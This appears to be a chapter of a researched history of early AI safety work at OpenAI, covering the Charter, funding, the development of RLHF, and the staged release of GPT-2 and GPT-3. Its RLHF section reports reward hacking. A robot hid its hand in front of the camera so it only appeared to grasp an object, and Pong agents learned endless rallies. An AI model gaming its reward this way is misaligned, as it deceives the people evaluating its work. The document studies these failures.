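The designers had assumed that a high score meant a good race, which is roughly true for people because they also want to win. The reward is easy to fix once someone has seen the boat circling. The worry is about systems whose designers can't see this kind of fault, or see it only after deployment. OpenAI's safety researchers can claim credit for noticing and publicising the fault early, but any company that sells AI agents would eventually have run into it and wanted to fix it.

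### The people OpenAI hired

By March 2017 Amodei and Christiano were both working at OpenAI. Schulman was already there, so the company employed half of the people who had written "Concrete Problems". Amodei led the technical safety work, which included the 2017 project with DeepMind on training agents from human preferences. OpenAI was recruiting from the same very small pool of safety researchers as DeepMind, so without Amodei and Christiano it would probably still have had a safety team, but a later or weaker one.

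The policy team grew alongside the technical one. Clark, a former technology journalist, ran it, and Miles Brundage joined in 2018 from the Future of Humanity Institute, shortly after leading a report on malicious uses of AI. Clark (2018) testified to a congressional subcommittee in April 2018, concentrating on ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI progress. He told the subcommittee that success in these areas would help keep the United States globally competitive. "Concrete Problems" had similarly approached machine-learning researchers by starting from things they already cared about.

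### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was a grant-maker whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had been one of the five people Altman first proposed as OpenAI's governors. OpenAI had approached it about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership and general support that OpenAI could spend on anything. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with another board member.

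Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on this involvement than on what the money would buy. It expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, an organisation at the front of the field would have far more influence than one that worked only on reducing risk.

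In the blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from it, the endorsement of a funder known for caring about safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

The grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but OpenAI expected to spend a tiny fraction of those pledges in its first few years. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that the expansion to 5,000 processors would cost at most $12 million in equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. A grant of $10 million a year could have paid for more than half of that. So Hoffman was probably right that OpenAI gained an endorsement, but it may well have gained useful money too, including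 money for making AI more capable.

OpenAI had already hired Amodei and Christiano when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so Karnofsky's arrival on the board didn't create the safety team. It didn't start OpenAI's retreat from openness either. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but reported that the disagreement had faded before the grant. Karnofsky may have protected the team or helped it grow, but a director's influence in private meetings is hard to document. Open Philanthropy itself planned to ask later whether the partnership had made any concrete difference.

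The funder and the researchers were also connected to each other. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships. Because of them, the researchers' ideas could have reached the board through Karnofsky, so treating his influence and theirs as separate causes may count the same influence twice.

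### The Charter

Musk resigned as OpenAI's co-chair in February 2018. Two months later OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of its principles for pursuing AGI. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the charter on April 10. OpenAI named no authors and credited two years of work and feedback from many people inside and outside the company. The safety and policy staff were presumably among them, but this is weaker evidence of their involvement than named authorship would be.

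OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It would consider the mission fulfilled even if someone else built AGI with its help. It then made four sets of commitments.

**Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It said its primary fiduciary duty, the duty to put someone else's interests before its own, was to humanity. It also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

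This gave employees a reason to object to a deal that suited only investors, and a similar idea of whom the board served lay behind the crisis of 2023. Its legal force is less clear. Musk quoted the mission in his complaint against OpenAI, but his case failed on timing, so the verdict didn't establish whether such promises bind the company. Nobody can properly test the promises about deploying AGI until AGI exists.

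OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to encouraging other developers to adopt it. Safety staff could cite this commitment when they asked for people or computers. But OpenAI didn't specify a budget or a share of its staff for this work, so managers could turn down almost any particular request without breaking the promise.

The most unusual commitment is that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

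The purpose is to make a race less dangerous. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another and needs a year to test its system properly. If the leader does all the tests, the follower will overtake it unless the follower stops competing and helps. But this works only if the leader believes, before it decides to cut the tests short, that the follower will keep its word.

OpenAI's wording makes that hard to believe. OpenAI decides whether a rival's values are acceptable and how close the rival is to AGI, and would often have to do so without seeing the rival's secret work. The promise requires nothing of OpenAI while it is ahead. Once it falls behind, its staff and investors have a strong incentive to conclude that the rival is not safety-conscious enough. OpenAI has never publicly declared that a competitor met the condition, so the clause remains untested. DeepMind, with safety-minded founders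 and its own safety team, would have been the obvious candidate in 2018, but several of OpenAI's founders had started the company largely to keep Google from winning.

**Technical leadership.** OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Staff who wanted larger models could cite this clause as easily as safety staff could cite the previous one. It also had a practical advantage because it described what the company was already doing.

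**Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI promised to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to make it publish less in future, but it also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

The clause was a forecast, not a rule, but employees who wanted to hold something back could point to it, and OpenAI acted on the idea within a year when it announced GPT-2. The idea was older than the safety team, since Sutskever had told Musk much the same thing in January 2016, in response to an outsider. The safety and policy staff can take credit for turning it into a practice if they decided what to hold back, for how long and on what evidence. A weakness of the clause is that a company can withhold research for commercial reasons and call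 them security concerns.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had reworded its aims elsewhere. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares successive versions and finds that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety. *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) says that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it doesn't repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing. An employee who wanted OpenAI to help a rival could still quote the Charter, but managers could now cite a newer document that requires less.

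## Training on human feedback, and whether safety work sped up AI

RLHF has the best-documented link to early safety researchers of any practice now common at AI companies. The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind worked on it together, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented it partly as a response to the worry that AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human values.

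Critics also cite RLHF as safety research that backfired, because its commercial usefulness gave companies more money and more reason to race.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning requires a reward, but many goals are easier to recognise than to define as a reward. A person can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but would struggle to describe the difference in terms of a robot's speed and height. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot to imitate. A person could score everything the agent does, but this may take thousands of hours because the agent needs so much practice.

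Christiano and colleagues asked people for much less. They trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour a person would prefer, and let the agent practise against its predictions. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, at first at random, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward from the reward model.
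2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives a number to each step of a clip. If the numbers for the first clip add up to A and those for the second add up to B, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

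P = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)),

where exp(A) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power A. Only the gap between A and B matters. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose that in one clip a robot jumps and tips backwards, and in the other it hops on the spot. The reward model gives these values:

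| Clip | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tipping backwards | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Hopping | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The predicted chance that a person prefers tipping is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. In training, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks tipping and 1.31 if they pick hopping, in which case training pushes the two totals closer together. People make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%.

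### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tried tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the agent improved substantially at most of them, but it never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it did better than a similar algorithm with access to the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

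The backflip had no existing score. The researchers supplied about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

The low cost was probably the most important finding. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He had considered using simulated feedback for the project, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

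The method also produced new kinds of reward hacking, because a reward model only estimates what people want, and people can judge only what they can see. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. Some agents playing Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

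### Earlier work on human preferences

Training AI on human feedback predates the safety researchers' work on it. Lambert's history of the field in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts with TAMER, a system W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009. People scored an agent's actions, and the agent learned a reward model from the scores. Riad Akrour and colleagues were training agents on human preferences by 2011, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's later work. Christiano's team took its method of asking for comparisons largely from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and two co-authors, who had tested that method with simulated feedback.

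Akrour's group had worked on small problems, where a researcher could choose the relevant features by hand and assume that the reward was a weighted sum of them. The 2017 method worked on larger problems, robots with dozens of moving parts and Atari games, with no hand-chosen features. Academics might have done the same once deep reinforcement learning became cheap enough, so the strongest claim the researchers can make is that they developed RLHF sooner than others would have.

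### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano wanted to use the method on language models almost immediately. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, an OpenAI language-model researcher, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and in 2018 started a larger team to work on the problem. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but it took until September 2019.

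*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) needed only 5,000 human comparisons to teach a model to continue text in a cheerful or descriptive style. Training a model to summarize took 60,000, and it mostly learned to copy whole sentences. The human judges liked the summaries, but they may have been relying on simple rules of thumb that the model had learned to exploit.

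The next attempt used larger models and supervised the judges more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) was trained on human feedback, and people preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage of human feedback came from longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods in models with 6.7 billion parameters.

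Stiennon and colleagues also had to stop the model from drifting into strange text that the reward model might misjudge. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

final reward = r − β × log(new probability / old probability)

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary. The two probabilities are the model's chances of writing that summary now and before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model has become 20 times as likely to write a summary, the penalty is about 0.3. The penalty came from earlier work on dialogue.

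Stiennon and colleagues said they were motivated partly by long-term worries about misaligned AI. Other groups were using human feedback on language for more ordinary reasons. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues had trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to improve a summariser. Others had applied human feedback to translation and story generation.

InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, brought the method into a commercial product. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

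1. The contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model answered 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to score better with the reward model.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was prompted with examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, while GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

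These figures measure how well the model satisfied OpenAI's contractors on requests that came mostly from the company's customers, and satisfying the contractors was only part of what safety researchers wanted. InstructGPT wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, and about as much when it did not. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. A model that follows instructions better is also more useful to malicious customers.

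### What labs use now

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used the InstructGPT method with slight changes to data collection. Lambert recalls that many companies still doubted they needed RLHF and thought imitating good answers was enough. By late 2023, training on preferences had become a basic requirement for releasing a good model. Some developers switched to direct preference optimisation, a method from May 2023 that trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

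RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers reward correct answers instead of predicted human approval. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers increasingly write a list of criteria and have another AI model grade each answer against it. AI models also make some of the comparisons that people used to make.

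Preference training still matters for qualities that no program can check. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned mainly from problems with checkable answers, but its last stage of training also used rewards from general preference models. Lambert says preference training mainly shapes a model's style and other subtle behaviour, with a smaller gain in ability.

### Would RLHF have come anyway?

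Christiano still thinks the early work was worthwhile. More ambitious ideas for controlling AI, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also involve learning from expensive human judgements. Researchers could hardly study where the simple method fails until somebody had built it, and sceptics had little reason to care about its possible failures. He also thinks that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that OpenAI's researchers developed it before it mattered commercially.

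These two claims are more compatible than they seem. Suppose safety researchers have the method working on language models in 2020, and companies first need it in 2022. If companies would have developed it themselves that year, the early work gives researchers two more years to study its failures and gives companies nothing. If companies would have taken until 2023, researchers gain three years and companies gain one. Early safety work helps research more than business only if companies can develop the method quickly once they want it.

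In a long comment on the post, a critic doubted that they could. The critic said that no lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT except Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. The critic put the time between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens the point. DeepMind is a partial counterexample, because it had also used human feedback to train dialogue systems by 2022. But Irving had moved there from OpenAI, so DeepMind didn't arrive at the method independently either.

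Christiano replied that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. The critic answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety. That seems fair, since Schulman had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. His role is good evidence that OpenAI didn't depend on Christiano, but not that it would have managed without any early safety researchers.

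A reasonable guess is that safety researchers brought RLHF for chatbots forward by one to three years. The 2019 work on summaries and dialogue suggests that the delay without them would have been short, because outsiders already had most of the components. The doubts Lambert describes suggest a longer delay, because many companies hesitated even after ChatGPT succeeded.

### Did it hasten the race?

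Christiano argued in a post that RLHF did little for companies' profits because imitating good answers works nearly as well. A critic found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT had set Google and Microsoft racing each other. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He or she estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

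Christiano answered that OpenAI's models had improved in other ways since GPT-3. He had seen comparisons between text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and the differences were real but modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could easily talk to it and most people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out by the time GPT-4 came out anyway.

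Both sides then argued about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. They were all guessing about its training, but it seemed to have had supervised training on conversations and no RLHF. The critic concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. Others replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not, so Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

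One commenter suggested that the good answers from imitation and RLHF are about equally good, but that RLHF is better at preventing bad ones. This would explain why Christiano saw only modest differences in ordinary use. It would also make RLHF more valuable than those comparisons imply, because a large company has to worry about the worst things its chatbot might write.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers than about the explanation. The critic guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very capable AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16. If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, its share of the critic's estimate is four to eight weeks. All of these figures rest on little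 data, and another commenter thought the investment total was too high, which would make $10 billion a larger percentage increase.

Both estimates may also be too low because they predate reasoning models. Lambert thinks people will come to see RLHF as the step that led to further investment in reinforcement learning for language models. The newer methods reuse much of RLHF's infrastructure and many of its ideas, so RLHF may have sped up their development too.

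Christiano's more general reply is that slowing AI down in this way would mostly backfire. If companies avoid making models useful, people underestimate what the models can do. When they find out, investment jumps and progress is more abrupt. He compares the strategy to lobbying for a more painful tax system in the hope that voters will oppose new taxes. He claims these effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of a delay. He also expects most useful safety research to happen when AI is close to being dangerous, which makes a few extra weeks in the 2010s worth little. Someone who thinks governments mainly need more time to prepare should value those weeks more.

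### The charge about GPT-3

Christiano thinks the stronger argument against safety researchers is that they helped train large language models in the first place. Tom Brown, who worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers on human preferences, was the first author of the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, and Amodei was the last author. The critic guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment in AI more than ChatGPT had.

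OpenAI's other leaders would almost certainly have wanted a larger model too. Ilya Sutskever was asking for an overwhelming advantage in hardware in 2017, and Radford was already building language models. Without Amodei and Brown, OpenAI would probably have trained something like GPT-3, but perhaps later or less well. Competition from Google is a weaker defence. Google had invented the transformer and had plenty of computers, but, as Christiano notes, it had originally decided not to scale up language models aggressively. If OpenAI had waited, Google might well not have built such a model straight away.

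Building GPT-3 also gave safety-minded staff a say in who could use it and researchers a more realistic system to study. Christiano's experience partly weakens the case for the research benefit. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the mid-sized GPT-3 models, but was off by about two orders of magnitude. Safety research did need larger models, but researchers could have worked on methods suited to small models while other people built the larger ones. He calls this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

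In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought this work might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That estimate covers only his own work, and Amodei and Brown probably contributed more.

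## Staged release: from GPT-2 to restricted access in 2026

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version of it, acting for the first time on its Charter's forecast that it would publish less. Its policy team played a leading part in the decision, which clearly links early safety researchers to staged release. It is harder to show that withholding GPT-2 did much good, or that it led to the limits labs now place on their models.

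The fullest account is Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, for which he interviewed 42 people in AI research between 2019 and 2021. Two of them, a senior OpenAI employee and a member of its policy team, appear under the pseudonyms Cameron and Robin. Both had reason to defend a controversial decision, but they spoke within about two years of it, so their memories were fairly fresh.

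### Worries about misuse

Most early writing on catastrophic AI was about systems that pursue the wrong goal. In 2016 Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine-learning researcher, argued on Quora that this focus was too narrow, because some people will build AI to pursue harmful goals of their own. In 2018 Miles Brundage and many co-authors, mostly Oxford and Cambridge academics but also some OpenAI staff, published a report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

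"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) pointed out that a program that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and that other researchers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. It left open whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication for security reasons, and called for more work on the question. A co-author at OpenAI told Toby Shevlane that it was easy to say people should figure out the right publication norms, and harder to do something about it.

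### How OpenAI decided

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it generated a story about a biologist from the University of La Paz who had come across them. Cameron recalls that staff tried out the model during 2018 and wondered whether to worry about "deep fakes for text". Some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, in an airport, he used it to generate fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He sent colleagues the results, noting which ones the model had produced on the first attempt, and they became much more alarmed.

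The staff also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron thought that if labs didn't start changing their publication habits while doing so still looked like a joke, they wouldn't be ready in five years, when it would matter a great deal. He and Robin both described the decision as partly symbolic.

In January 2019, Google researchers wrote a blog post about Transformer-XL, a related network design, and listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting applications. The post made Cameron and his colleagues hurry, because they concluded that other people would soon start discussing the same ability and they wanted to frame the discussion first.

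This is fairly good evidence about what would have happened without the policy team. OpenAI's founders had accepted since 2016 that they would one day share less, but somebody still had to decide when to start and with which model. Without the team, a lab would probably have published the first convincing text generator in the usual way within months, including its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy.

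OpenAI eventually released all four versions of GPT-2.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters |
| --- | --- |
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its GPT-2 release strategy again in six months. It changed its position to "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, makes this look like a single plan.

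Staged release works only if the model can do something new and risky, other groups that could build it hold back, and the lab learns something at one stage that could change the next.

### A new ability from familiar methods

GPT-2 wrote better than earlier models but used much the same methods. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous now, because it had beaten the previous best result on a standard test by 0.8. Another wrote that the work was well within the mainstream, and that OpenAI seemed to assume its technology was somehow special.

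A lab that calls its model dangerous is also claiming to have built something powerful. Many researchers therefore saw the warning about GPT-2 as a bid for credit or investment, and some resented that journalists had tried the model before other scientists could.

Having to name a new danger also narrowed the discussion. Language models can aid surveillance by sorting and searching large amounts of text, but GPT-2 was at best slightly better at this than models that were already public. Withholding it would have done little to limit surveillance, so OpenAI concentrated on fake writing.

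Researchers at Cornell showed readers news articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. That makes the worry about disinformation reasonable, although a propagandist would still have needed someone to pick out the good articles.

### Who held back

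Training a copy of GPT-2 took roughly $25,000–50,000 of cloud computing, which many groups could afford. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had replicated it. Several groups made public decisions about what to share:

| Group | Month in 2019 | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | May | Withheld the largest version of Grover, a fake-news generator, then released it in September |
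| Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | June | Announced that he would publish a copy, then decided not to |
| NVIDIA, a chip company | August | Published training code for a larger model but not its weights |
| Two graduate students at Brown University | August | Published a copy with 1.5 billion parameters |
| Salesforce, a software company | September | Published CTRL, a similar model with 1.6 billion parameters |

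More groups cooperated than the critics had expected, though not all of them shared OpenAI's fears. Hugging Face, which made a chatbot at the time, trained its own version and waited for OpenAI to release first. AI21 Labs in Israel did the same, although it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news. Cameron said NVIDIA withheld its weights to avoid bad publicity.

Leahy distrusted authority, thought OpenAI was hoarding information, and found GPT-2 more attractive to copy because it was forbidden. Google gave him computing time that he valued at about $43,000. It had a commercial reason to help, since researchers who built large models on its chips would find it easier to keep using them. Leahy then announced that he would publish his copy on July 1 unless someone changed his mind.

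Jack Clark and two of GPT-2's creators talked to Leahy for about an hour. Clark described how Russia had used disinformation on social media, which made Leahy take the risk more seriously but didn't change his decision. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit that had worked with DeepMind on interruptible agents, said that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm. But he argued that labs needed to get used to caution before somebody built something truly dangerous, and Leahy agreed immediately.

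Leahy's copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest model OpenAI had already released, so publishing it would have made little difference. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, one reader suspected that Leahy had mainly responded to attention from important people. The post's author replied that an hour with OpenAI had not persuaded Leahy, which seems a good answer. But Leahy already admired MIRI, unlike most people who could copy a model. In 2020 nearly 500 organisations had papers accepted at one large machine-learning conference, too many for anyone to hold a private conversation with each.

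OpenAI's limits on access to GPT-2 also provoked some of the copying. The Grover team had wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI offered them only a demonstration of one of the smaller models, so the team built its own. They showed that it could also help detect fake articles, and gave the full version to researchers who emailed and appeared genuine. Grover's lead author thought the real danger was keeping such models from researchers, because defenders would have nothing to study. The students at Brown, who had also failed to get access, used about $500,000 of free computing from Google on ten attempts to copy GPT-2, though one of them thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

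Salesforce did not follow OpenAI's example, but felt it had to explain why. Its researchers argued that openness helps defenders and that scientists cannot be expected to regulate themselves. They consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, an industry and nonprofit body, and used its list of questions about the effects of publishing, but kept their answers confidential. A lab doesn't go to this trouble over a mere habit, so OpenAI seems to have created a norm that lasted a few months.

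Shevlane calls the result a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person had to wait four to seven months to download something like the largest GPT-2. By the time OpenAI released that model in November, the delay no longer protected anyone.

### What OpenAI learned between stages

OpenAI's staff watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and said the discussion had died down by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Staff found a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was carrying them out.

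This is reasonable evidence that amateurs were slow to use GPT-2, but weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who don't usually plan in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues said so, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

OpenAI also learned that fake text was hard to detect automatically. It wanted a detector to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. If machines wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, a detector that correctly classified 95% of each kind would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 495 articles by people, so only 16% of its warnings would be correct. With 99.9% accuracy, about 91% of its warnings would be correct.

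In August OpenAI said the research on fake news had made it more cautious about releasing language models, and that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans. It still released the largest model three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that although other developers had released larger models since August, OpenAI wanted to complete a test case for future labs. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision. Because of that spread, withholding the model would have had little effect even if the research had been more alarming.

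A small policy team also had to do most of the research. In April 2019 one of Cameron's colleagues frightened him by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough evidence to make good decisions. OpenAI partnered with only four outside groups, which studied whether people believed GPT-2's articles, what extremists could do with the model, its biases, and how to detect its writing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Outside testers might otherwise soften their criticism for fear that the lab would cut them off.

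OpenAI learned more from staging the release of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with captions. It had worried about surveillance, but after the first release people began using CLIP to steer image generators, which Robin said had not been one of OpenAI's main concerns.

A lab can also lose control of a model before its staged release is complete. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's computers before it released the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

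### GPT-3 behind a paid interface

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and, in June 2020, launched an application programming interface (API) that let customers send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive its reply. Because customers did not have their own copies of the model, OpenAI could scan what went in and came out, approve developers before they built products with it, and cut off anyone who broke its rules.

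GPT-3's size also made it much harder for other labs to copy, and did more to limit its spread than persuasion had done for GPT-2. Shevlane cites estimates that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, about 124 times the 2.5 × 10²¹ for GPT-2. If the cost rose in proportion, a copy would have cost $3–6 million in computing instead of $25,000–50,000. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had released an open version as good.

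The interface also eased the conflict with researchers, who could now test a model without being trusted with its weights. They still couldn't examine the model's internals, and OpenAI could change the terms of access.

Accounts differ on whether the API was a safety measure or a business. Robin called it a way of following up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". Cameron's account is more mixed. He said researchers built an internal version in early 2020 because OpenAI learned more about its models when more staff used them. They then realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion the year before, and Cameron acknowledged an incentive to show that OpenAI could make money.

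Revenue alone is enough to explain the API. A company can hardly charge for a model that anyone can download for free, and other companies already sold AI through APIs. So early safety researchers probably did little or nothing to hasten the API's release. They more plausibly shaped its rules about harmful uses, its approval of developers, and its monitoring, though even a company with no safety team would have wanted to keep out some customers who might embarrass it.

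Selling GPT-3 also worked against one of the safety aims. Cameron said that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months, partly out of concern about AGI, and then made it long and dull to avoid attention. But OpenAI needed attention for its product, and when early customers posted examples of GPT-3 writing code, tweets about it rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours around July 20. If the aim was to avoid encouraging rivals, the API probably undid much of what the dull paper had achieved.

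### Older practices and Google's chatbots

OpenAI called its February 2019 decision on GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and noted that security and biotechnology researchers had long debated how to release dangerous information. A security researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the software's maker first and waits for a repair before publishing the details. GPT-2 fits this pattern badly because nobody can repair the public's tendency to believe fake news. OpenAI hoped people would become more sceptical during the delay, but it had no way to tell when they had become sceptical enough.

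Salesforce cited security research to support the opposite conclusion, arguing that defenders need access to the tools attackers might use. The analogy with security therefore gave labs terms for discussing whether to publish, but didn't settle the question.

Software companies had also long used beta tests, in which a limited group tries an unfinished product before everyone else. OpenAI launched the GPT-3 interface as a beta. Companies use an ordinary beta test to learn whether the product works for its users. The policy staff's more distinctive contribution was to ask, with GPT-2, whether a working product would harm people who never used it. OpenAI said it might stop the release if it found such harm.

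Google is the most useful comparison because it also held back language models. In January 2020 its researchers announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on social media conversations. They did not release the weights or even a public demonstration, citing the challenges of safety and bias.

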